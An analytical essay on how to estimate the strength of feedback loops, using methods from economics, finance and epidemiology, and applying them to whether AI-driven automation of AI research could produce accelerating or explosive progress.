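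In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate how much information is lost when research effort and progress grow together. They want to estimate how much extra effort speeds up progress and how much past progress slows it down by using up the easy ideas. If effort and progress both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of these two effects. In their US data for 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. By their rule of thumb, the effective sample for estimating the effects separately is 1 − 0.974², or about 5 percent, of the actual sample, so 67 yearly observations are worth about 3. They could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that research effort had no effect. Regressing each series on the other and multiplying the slopes would give a gain of 0.95 and an amplification factor of 19,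 even though productivity grew only 1.4 percent a year.

The ratio is still useful. If effort drives progress and both grow steadily, dividing the growth of progress by the growth of effort gives the return to research, even if progress also attracts more effort. But the data can't confirm that effort drives progress.

The same difficulty affects AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, notes that training compute and algorithmic innovation are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell how much each has improved models. It addresses this partly by comparing models that share a training recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the yearly algorithmic progress researchers report may depend on compute budgets, which grew steadily by a factor of 4.1 a year. If that is right, a slowdown in compute growth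 would also slow algorithmic progress, however many AI researchers were at work.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that compute has grown at nearly the same rate as AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The paper's forecasting model assumes that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, which rules out runaway growth through AI labour from the start. The similar growth rates fit that assumption, but they also fit a loop in which better models do more of the research.

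Measurement errors can create false relationships too. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually calculate it as the part of capability growth that compute doesn't explain. If capability improves as much as it would have with twelve times the compute, then efficiency tripled if compute grew fourfold, but rose sixfold if compute only doubled. Overestimating compute growth therefore means underestimating efficiency growth, and vice versa. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute after 2024.

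### Short histories and changing links

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how little can be concluded from a short data series. The paper examines how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, a large increase in AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage would hold them back. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years.

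Using computing power directly gave an estimate of 2.58. Using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that this computing power could run gave −0.10, effectively zero. The estimates differed because computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier had become more expensive as models grew. Both versions fit the data well, explaining 86 and 98 percent of the variation. The paper describes its results as robust, but one of its checks, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

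Whitfill and Wu also guessed some of the inputs. They had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They also name simultaneity as a limitation. Correcting for it with local wages gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13, so the contradiction remained.

Waiting for more years of data is of limited help because the links are changing. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. The link from AI to research was probably quite different by August, although spending is not the same as useful work. If a link had a strength of 0.1 for three years and 0.5 in the fourth, an estimate from all four years might be near 0.2, which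 is too high for the first three years and far too low for the fourth.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds no statistically significant change over time in a different link, the one from compute to benchmark scores. This is some evidence that the link is stable, but the starting estimate of 0.64 has a standard error of 0.25, which gives a 95 percent range of about 0.15 to 1.14. The link could therefore have changed a good deal without the study detecting it.

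The trends also don't show how long each loop's delays are. If two series grow exponentially at a constant rate, shifting one by six months or two years doesn't change how well they fit.

Benchmark scores can also mislead. A loop's gain doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, as long as a given score always means the same ability. But developers know which tests people use to compare models and have good reason to train for them, which can raise scores more than ability. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this sort of gap by separating narrow capabilities, which might improve on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Suppose a new model gains 10 points, 4 of them from practice on similar questions. If each point used to bring 1 percent more research output, applying that relationship to the new score predicts a 10 percent rise, when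 the true rise is 6 percent.

### Does one series predict the other?

Causes come before their effects, and the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on this ordering. It measures whether past values of x improve a forecast of y beyond what y's own past allows. If they do, x is a useful predictor of y, but it may still have no effect on y.

People often act on what they expect, so umbrella sales in the morning may predict rain in the afternoon. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. If investors expect a better model and pay for more chips a year in advance, spending will predict capability even where the expected improvement is the reason for the spending. A shared cause that acts with two different delays has a similar effect. A new generation of chips might lead companies to hire at once and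 raise benchmark scores half a year later. Hiring would then predict the scores even if the new staff contributed nothing to them.

The test can also miss real causes. If a heating system responds to the weather forecast and cancels every change it can foresee, the indoor temperature will vary only in ways the system did not foresee, and past heating will not predict those changes. The economist Robert Hetzel describes how rapid money growth in the early 1980s failed to predict higher inflation, but he still holds that inflation is a monetary phenomenon. Infrequent data can also mislead. With yearly figures, a loop that takes six months goes round twice between observations, so both directions of influence seem to happen at once.

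Timing can sometimes reveal that feedback exists. With 500 simulated observations, Engee finds that the input correlates with both later and earlier output, and that the correlation with earlier output mostly vanishes once the feedback is off. This works because the outside signal in the simulation is random noise, whereas steadily growing series correlate at every lead and lag, with or without a loop. Even in the simulation, the test detects only the presence of feedback, not its strength, and few people doubt that feedback is present in AI research.

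## Which methods can recover a loop's strength?

Researchers need more than records of how two quantities have moved together to work out a loop's strength. They can experiment on single links, find a shock from outside the loop, learn how long one trip round the loop takes, use the exact times of events, or model the whole system. Each method relies on assumptions that fit some AI loops much better than others.

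### Measuring the links one at a time

The most direct approach is to measure each link separately and multiply the results. Experiments are best for this because the experimenter decides what changes. Suppose an AI company randomly chooses which of its research teams get a new model first. If those teams then improve algorithms faster, the model is the likely cause, since they weren't chosen for their earlier success. A second experiment could train models with and without the improvements on the same number of chips to measure how much capability they add. If the two links were 0.5 and 0.8, the loop's gain would be 0.4.

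This method works only if the list of links is complete. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, any path missing from the diagram counts as zero. If a loop strength estimate of 0.4 left out a path through revenue worth 0.3, the true amplification factor would be 3.3 instead of 1.7. Errors in the link estimates also compound because the estimates are multiplied together.

A trial can also measure one team's speed-up accurately but overstate the speed-up for the whole company. If one team in ten gets AI assistants and wants to run twice as many experiments, it can borrow chips from the other nine. If all ten teams get assistants and want to do the same, there aren't enough chips, so the speed-up is smaller.

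Economists studying older industries have mostly had to estimate links from historical records. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which cover industries from farming to semiconductors, put the effect of existing technology on the flow of new discoveries well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. These estimates assume that research effort drove the progress. AI companies could test the equivalent assumption directly, since they control which staff use which models, but a convincing trial would have to cover whole departments and run for months.

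### Following a shock

In an earlier example, research effort and capability each raised the other with a strength of 0.5, and an ordinary regression gave a misleading 0.8. Suppose a donor who knows nothing about AI permanently adds 3 units of research effort. Capability rises by 1.5, which attracts another 0.75 of effort, and so on until effort is up by 4 and capability by 2. Dividing 2 by 4 gives 0.5, the true strength of the link from effort to capability. Dividing the total rise in effort by the original 3 gives an amplification factor of 1.33, which corresponds to the loop's gain of 0.25.

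Economists would call the donation an instrumental variable, because it changes one quantity and affects the other only through that change. If the donor also paid for training chips that directly raised capability by 1, the estimate of the link would be 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the mistake could not be detected from the data.

Researchers can also track the response over time, which gives a curve called an impulse response. If each trip round the loop takes six months, effort is up by 3 at first, by 3.75 after six months and by 3.94 after a year. The curve shows both the loop's delay and its strength if researchers record it for long enough.

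Central banks supply some of the best-known shocks. On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75 percent, when investors had expected 5 percent. Activity in the market for share-index contracts jumped almost immediately, and Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, treat this as an unambiguous case of outside news. Only the unexpected quarter point counts as a shock, because traders had already acted on the rest. Economists use such surprises to measure how interest rates affect the wider economy, but they disagree about how well the surprises isolate that effect. Investors may read an unexpected cut as a sign that the central bank foresees trouble, which would move prices regardless of the change in the interest rate.

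Shocks that researchers could study in AI include a fire at a chip factory, a sudden export rule, or an outage of AI coding assistants. An outage is easy to date and hard to foresee, but one lasting a day would be too short to affect the next model, so researchers could use it to measure a single link at most. An export rule could affect the whole loop, but companies that hear about it early will stockpile chips, so researchers would need to start measuring at the first rumour. They would also need monthly figures on spending, chips and capability from before and after the event.

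### Working back from growth

Epidemiologists often know how fast an infection is spreading before they know its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. R is the gain of the loop from cases to further cases. To calculate it from the growth rate, they need the generation interval, the time between one infection and the next in the chain.

If every interval has the same length T and cases grow continuously at rate r, then R is simply the factor by which cases grow in one interval:

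R = e^(rT)

With growth of 10 percent a month and an interval of three months, R is e^0.3, or 1.35. If the intervals vary, some infections happen early and start chains of their own sooner, so a smaller R produces the same growth. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, give a formula for any spread of intervals:

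1/R = the average of e^(−rt) over all intervals t

If the intervals are exponentially distributed, with short ones most common and a few very long, the formula becomes R = 1 + rT. The same growth rate and average interval give R = 1.30.

The spread of the intervals matters more when an infection grows a lot within one interval. In 1918, influenza cases in American cities grew by about 20 percent a day. Wallinga and Lipsitch use intervals averaging 2.85 days, from a later study of Japanese households. They get a reproduction number of 1.57 from the exponential assumption, 1.77 from equal intervals and 1.73 from the observed intervals. For hepatitis C, with growth of 9.6 percent a year and an average interval of 20 years, the exponential assumption gives 2.9 and equal intervals give 6.8.

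In late January 2020, seven research groups published estimates of COVID-19's basic reproductive number within four days, mostly from similar Chinese case reports. Their central estimates ran from roughly 2 to 5.5. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020) compared the models in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* by reducing each one to a growth rate, an average interval between successive infections, and a measure of how much intervals vary. One group's range, 2.0 to 3.1, came entirely from allowing the average interval to be anything from 6 to 10 days. Another group reported 3.6 to 4.0 after fixing the interval at 7.6 days. Park and colleagues conclude that many of the estimates were overconfident because the groups ignored this kind of uncertainty.

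The method uses growth rates, which are among the few things that researchers can measure in AI, but it assumes that the loop produces all of the growth. Suppose investors increase spending on AI research by 10 percent a month, progress grows at the same rate, and AI contributes nothing to the research. With a three-month cycle, the formulas would still return 1.3 or more for a loop with a gain of zero, because they return a number above 1 for anything that grows. Epidemiologists can correct for infections that arrive from abroad. If 100 cases in one cycle lead to 130 in the next, but 60 of the 130 people caught the disease elsewhere, R is 0.7 rather than 1.3. AI researchers could similarly subtract the progress that came from new money and new staff, but that requires an estimate of the links.

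AI cycles also vary in length, from a few weeks for a software improvement to years for a chip factory. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* extends the formula to groups with different intervals, but the extended version requires a separate interval distribution for each group and the strength of contact between groups. For AI, someone would have to record how long an advance in one model takes to contribute to the next.

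### Counting triggered events

Some loops leave a record of dated events, such as earthquakes, trades or accidents. Researchers can use this record to estimate how many further events each event triggers, usually with a model called a Hawkes process. In this model, outside events arrive at a background rate, and every event makes others more likely for a while. The branching ratio is the average number of events that one event directly triggers, so it is a loop gain. With a ratio of 0.7, 100 outside events lead to about 333 events in total. Earlier events triggered about 233 of these, or 70 percent, so the ratio is also the share of activity that the system generates itself.

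Researchers estimate the branching ratio by choosing a formula for how an event's influence fades, then finding the background rate and branching ratio that make the observed times most probable. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) did this for 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They assumed that influence fades exponentially and used windows of 10 to 30 minutes so that the background rate would stay roughly constant. The ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attributed the rise to automated trading.

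Their most striking evidence comes from comparing two market falls in spring 2010. On 27 April, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded the debt of Greece and Portugal. On 6 May, in the "flash crash", a large sell order set off a rush of automated trading and prices collapsed within minutes. The price falls and trading volumes were similar. On 27 April the branching ratio stayed within its usual range, as we would expect if news caused the fall. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak, which would raise the amplification factor from 3.6 to 20. The ratio was already unusually high at 14:30, 15 minutes before the peak, when the trading rate was still similar to that on 27 April.

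Filimonov and Sornette suggest that the ratio could provide early warnings. Two days are too few to support this, especially since ordinary trading also exceeds their threshold for an abnormal reading, the 95th percentile, about one time in 20. The contrast between the days is still good evidence that the method can distinguish a fall caused by news from one driven by feedback.

### The dispute over financial markets

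Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same futures and found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout 1998–2011, with no upward trend. They let each event's influence fade much more slowly, by a power law, and fitted the model to two months of data at a time. They argued that the short windows had missed most of the feedback in the early years. To test this, they simulated markets with a ratio of exactly 1 in which only the speed of reactions increased over the years. When they fitted the exponential model to 30-minute windows of the simulated data, the estimated ratio was below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published one.

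Filimonov and Sornette replied that two months of trading mixes busy and quiet days, and that the model mistakes the difference for feedback. A simple calculation shows how. If events are independent, the variance of the number per hour equals its mean. Triggering makes events bunch together and raises the variance, so one way to estimate the ratio is

branching ratio = 1 − √(mean / variance).

Now suppose that no event triggers another, and that the background rate is 80 events an hour on half the days and 120 on the rest. The mean hourly count is 100. Its variance is 500, with 100 from chance and 400 from the difference between days. The formula then gives a ratio of 0.55, although the true ratio is zero.

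In markets, the daily number of price changes varied by a factor of 2 to 5 within two months. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events with the real daily averages and fitted the slowly fading model to them. The estimated ratio stayed near 1 for almost all 14 years, and the standard check of fit did not detect the problem. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but their correction still leaves any departure from that pattern, including the burst after the Fed's surprise cut, to be counted largely as feedback.

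Later work by Sornette's group supports this reply. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, warn that mishandling trends and shocks makes data appear to have long memory. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, allow the background to shift and find ratios that are usually far from 1 and depend little on the length of the window. But a flexible background can also absorb real feedback. If it follows total activity closely enough, the estimated ratio falls towards zero however strong the feedback is.

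More data of the same kind may not settle this. Herrera-Marín (2026) proves in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that a finite record can't reliably distinguish slow feedback from outside arrivals. Halving an estimate's error normally takes four times as much data, but Herrera-Marín's formula implies that it takes about 19 times as much in the worst case if influence fades as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues found over long periods.

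The estimate also depends on what counts as an event. American shares trade on many exchanges, and the combined price feed often records one price move as two changes less than a millisecond apart, because the exchanges' updates arrive at slightly different times. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded shares and found that about half of the recorded changes were temporary states of this sort. Counting them tripled the estimated triggering within one second. Lee also stresses that "triggering" in these models means that one event helps predict another, not that it causes it.

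All of this applies to counts of AI incidents. If three newspapers report one accident in the same week and a database lists three incidents, the model will estimate that some incidents triggered others. If AI use doubles, incidents will become more frequent without any of them causing another. Cyberattacks are probably the closest existing case. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) found that accounting for newly published software flaws could halve the estimated share of attacks that earlier attacks had triggered. A study of AI incidents would need hundreds of separate events with exact dates, plus independent records of AI use and press attention. Even then, events in the standard model can only make further events more likely, so it can't measure a balancing loop in which an accident leads to rules that prevent others.

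### Ranking loops in a simulation

When many loops interact, researchers can build a system dynamics model, adjust its settings until it reproduces past data, and then work out which loops drive the result. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) describes a way to do this last step using only the values from an ordinary simulation run. At each time step, the link from one variable to another is scored by the share of the second variable's change that came from the first. If revenue rises by 4, of which 3 comes from new customers and 1 from higher prices, the link from customers to revenue scores 0.75. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives the loop's score, and a loop is dominant if it explains at least half of the change across the model.

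These scores measure contributions, which can differ a lot from sensitivities. If the number of customers stays the same for a month, its link scores zero, even though another customer would still bring in as much money. For the same reason, *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) acknowledges that the method can't identify which loops dominate when a system is in equilibrium. A thermostat that held a room at exactly 20 degrees would score zero, and so would safeguards that kept harm from AI perfectly steady.

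Other ranking methods measure slightly different things. Eigenvalue analysis calculates how much the system's behaviour would change if a loop's gain changed, which is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. However, the mathematics is harder, and analysts sometimes have to alter the model to apply it. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact* (2020) proposes another measure, partly because a loop's gain alone does not show its effect on each quantity in the loop. Large models are also hard to search. A well-known model of city growth has 43,722,744 feedback loops, and the search procedure in *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) will probably find strong ones but is not guaranteed to find the strongest.

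Even a perfect ranking of loops would apply only to the model. Suppose AI capability has grown by 40 percent a year. In one model, capability drives its own growth through AI research. In another, investors increase their spending every year regardless of capability, and capability grows as a result. Both models can fit the record exactly, but the research loop would rank first in one and be absent from the other. To choose between them, modellers would have to measure some links independently or find an outside shock to which the models predict different responses.

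This makes simulations more useful for combining measured links than for discovering their strength. For the main AI loops, the most promising starting points are these:

| AI loop | Method to try first | What it would need | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Experiments on each link | Random access to new models for whole departments, and records of the improvements they find | Missing paths, or chip shortages that a small trial doesn't create |
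| Revenue and investment | Outside shocks | Sudden changes in chip supply or funding, with monthly spending and revenue | Investors and companies act before the shock arrives |
| Chip technology and robots | Growth and cycle time | Construction times, and the share of growth that outside money pays for | Crediting the loop with growth that investors caused |
| Model-written text | Experiments on the whole loop | Several generations of models trained on known mixtures of human and model text | Mixtures unlike those that developers use |
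| Competition | Shocks that hit a single developer | Testing times for each release by every major developer | The shock affects rivals directly as well |
| Interacting AI systems | Hawkes model | Exact times of each system's actions, and of outside news | Shifts in background activity that look like triggering |
| Incidents and rules | Outside shocks | Accidents due to chance, with dates for later rules and counts of later harm | Accidents become more common as AI use grows |
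| Several loops together | Fitted simulation | Separate measurements of the main links, and rival models to compare | Ranking loops that exist only in the model |

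## How strong is the loop from AI to AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most developed estimate of the AI research loop, estimating each link separately. Their inputs imply a gain of about 0.59, which would turn a 1 percent improvement in algorithms into one of about 2.4 percent. A loop of this strength adds a lot to progress but can't keep speeding it up without more people or chips. One of the three inputs comes from a survey of a single company's engineers, so the gain could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

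The loop runs from algorithmic efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from research effort back to efficiency. Its gain is the product of three numbers:

gain = return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

≈ 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency from one percent more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If the second number is 0.09, each extra index point raises research effort by about 9 percent. If the third is 6.5, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the score.

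The paper fixes the first and third figures and calculates that the second would have to be 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, for self-sustaining acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive. The paper does not multiply the figures into a gain. The 0.59 and the long-run growth calculated from it below follow from the paper's model and inputs, but it does not report them.

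### The return to research

When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, falls to about a third each year. For effort, they round the growth of staff and chips to a tripling each year. Efficiency and effort therefore grow at the same rate, so the return is 1.

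Combining researchers and chips into one measure of effort requires assuming that companies minimise their costs. Such a company moves money towards whichever input achieves more per dollar, until the elasticity of effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of the budget. If staff take 40 percent of research spending, 1 percent more staff raises effort by 0.4 percent. Outsiders don't know the shares, but staff and chips grew at about the same rate, so the shares make little difference to the estimated growth in effort. The calibration leaves out the chips that run AI researchers, because they were a small part of spending until recently. Leaving them out may soon be a mistake, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

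Efficiency growth is less certain. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year across all stages of training. With effort growing as before, an efficiency gain of 10 times a year would make the return to research 2.1.

These estimates depend on knowing how much compute each model took, which companies rarely publish. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with at most 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, had written that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

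Overestimating compute by the same factor every year wouldn't change the estimated growth in efficiency, but a growing overestimate would hide some of that growth. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the 6.5 is right, that difference corresponds to about 12 times as much effective compute. The return to research would be more than twice as high if both models used the same training compute than if Opus 4.8 used four times as much. That difference is enough to push the gain above 1. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may well have used more compute.

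### From efficiency to capability

The 6.5 is the slope of a line fitted to models' index scores against the logarithm of their training compute. It measures how capability responds to compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability responds to efficiency in the same way, so if a new method makes training twice as efficient, the same chips should produce the model that previously required twice as many. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the best measured of the links.

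The slope may still be too steep, because a regression that ignores release dates would attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The assumption that compute and efficiency are interchangeable is also doubtful, because some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the change from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The Transformer made training about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 Transformer gives about 91 times.

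Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once compute is the bottleneck. AI researchers could then keep improving algorithms, but models would stop getting more capable until somebody bought more chips.

They also give a reason to doubt this would happen. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do large runs. A company with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, as many university laboratories already do. The past record can't show how much such a search would find.

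### From capability to research effort

The middle number, 0.09, is the weakest of the three. In a survey for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, because studies had found no clear benefit by then. They spread the fourfold rise over the 16 index points gained since, which works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken about a twelvefold rise.

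Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would at least halve the middle number. Research effort also includes chips, so it grows by less than engineers' productivity does. In one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same share of research spending, quadrupling each engineer's output raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 percent per index point.

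The paper also estimates the number without surveys, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. In older studies, this measure is 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. An estimate of 0.09 would require companies to spend 30 to 60 percent of their research budgets on running AI, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low compared with staff and experiments. Reaching the threshold of 0.15 would require at least half. This method therefore suggests a weaker loop than the survey method does. However, it relies on studies of earlier models and assumes that companies already spend their money in the best way, which is doubtful for a tool that has changed so much within a year.

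However, the 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points probably added more than the early ones. If productivity rose by only half over the first 8 points and then reached four times its starting level over the next 8, the gain would have been about 0.33 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. If productivity had risen by less than about 17 percent by the halfway point, the gain in the second half would already have been above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the link has been strengthening, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

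In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Better evidence on this link has to come from inside AI companies, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What a gain of 0.59 does to growth

The long-run multiplier of 1 / (1 − gain) comes from a short calculation. Suppose that staff, chips and other outside inputs grow at a constant rate, and that efficiency would grow at rate h without any help from AI. AI's contribution to research rises in proportion to the growth of efficiency, so in the long run

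growth of efficiency = h + gain × growth of efficiency,

and solving for growth gives

growth of efficiency = h / (1 − gain).

With a gain of 0.59, long-run growth is about 2.4 times h. This multiplier applies to the continuous growth rate, so if efficiency would triple each year without AI's help, it would rise about 14-fold a year with it (3^2.4 ≈ 14).

This result assumes that the elasticities stay constant and that the outside inputs keep growing for long enough. How long that takes depends on how quickly research responds to effort, and the return to research does not reveal this. A return of 1 could mean that more effort helps a lot but each advance makes the next much harder, or that both effects are small. If 1 percent more effort immediately makes discovery 0.5 percent faster, and outside inputs triple each year, growth needs about 4.6 years to get within a tenth of its long-run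 rate. Staff and chips would by then have grown about 160-fold. Hardly any company could keep that up, so a constant gain of 0.59 would in practice raise growth by less than 2.4 times. (Loops through revenue and investment, which the calibration leaves out, could help to pay for those inputs.)

### If AI did all the research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI that can do all AI research would set off a runaway loop. Automation alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Ideas could get harder to find faster than the AI improves.

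Complete automation makes the loop easier to analyse. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If AI runs 1 percent more efficiently, the same chips can run 1 percent more AI researchers. Research effort therefore rises by 1 percent, and the loop's gain equals the return to research. If the return is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips or people.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates this return for several kinds of software, using the research by Erdil and colleagues discussed earlier. Its best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure the effect of every accepted change. Epoch AI converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The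 estimated return was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 percent range of about 0.54 to 1.12. If AI research resembles work on Stockfish, full automation would more likely than not leave the loop just below the threshold.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, linear programming, reinforcement learning and programs that solve logic problems. The median estimate was above 1 in all four, but none was significantly different from 1. Each estimate relied on a single average growth rate for progress and measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The vision estimate also concerns the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns the amount of experience needed. Reducing either doesn't directly let more AI researchers run on the same chips.

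Software still looks much more favourable to acceleration than the economy as a whole. One estimate of the return to research in the United States economy is 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication found 0.25. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 for AI is within the range for Stockfish. With a return this close to the threshold, full automation could produce acceleration that either lasts or slowly fades, and we can't determine which from the existing data.

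Ord adds that these models describe a growing number of equally clever researchers. They leave out the possibility that AI also gets better at research, so a return slightly below 1 does not rule out an explosion. Modelling growing intelligence would require a way to measure it, and there is no agreed measure of intelligence.

### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Research also requires chips to run experiments. We can learn little about this constraint from the chess estimate, because testing a chess program takes much less compute than training a large language model. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, the effect on progress depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

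Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and the number of AI researchers then grows 100-fold with no extra chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

Even a billion researchers could not quite double the research effort if the elasticity were 0.5, but if it were 2, they could keep increasing that effort by planning experiments better and running smaller ones.

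Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. Suppose a 1 percent rise in past progress directly raises the flow of new discoveries by 0.4 percent, and a 1 percent rise in research effort raises it by 0.7 percent. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, research effort eventually comes almost entirely from labour, the two effects add up to 1.1, and growth becomes explosive. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and labour counts for half of effort, the second effect falls to 0.35 and the total is only 0.75. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips caps research effort, and only the 0.4 remains. An explosion would then require a 1 percent rise in past progress to directly raise the flow of discoveries by more than 1 percent, which would have made an explosion possible with human researchers alone. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

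Their own estimates of the elasticity, 2.58 and about zero, fall on both sides of the dividing line. The near-zero figure, which counts the large experiments a company could run, has an additional weakness. Whitfill and Wu's single ratio of research to training compute, one to three, fixes that count in advance. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if it were the same every year, but there is little reason to think it was. (Anthropic has since published figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.)

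Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that tested what happens when a company spends more on an AI agent. The agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agent's first improvements cost less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. It seems to have run out of easy improvements and failed to find harder ones. This is one run on one small problem, and a better agent might get further. Still, the result suggests that running more copies of the same model adds less than a fixed elasticity would predict, which would weaken the loop between one model and the next.

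### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev splits the top half of the reproduction number into two parts, which makes another possible bottleneck visible:

(potential effect of better AI on research × share of that effect that survives) / rate at which research gets harder.

The share of a potential productivity gain that survives depends on how well a company reviews, tests and adopts what its AI produces. For example, a 1 percent improvement might have the potential to raise research productivity by 0.8 percent while making further research 0.5 percent harder. If half of the potential gain survives, the reproduction number is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the company clears its backlog of untested ideas and the share rises to 70 percent, the number becomes 1.12, which crosses the threshold of 1 without a better model. Burtsev therefore argues that the threshold does not correspond to any particular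 level of AI capability.

If capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the reproduction number equals the gain calculated above, so Cunningham and colleagues' inputs imply a value of 0.59. Burtsev does not offer a competing estimate, because existing evidence does not separate the three parts. The simulations instead vary the potential effect over a 30-fold range. AI takes about 53 years to get from general human-like competence to superintelligence at the low end of that range, and less than six months at the high end. The time needed to reach general competence varies much less, from 21 years to 4.5 years. We could therefore forecast accurately when AI will match people and still know little about how fast it would improve afterwards.

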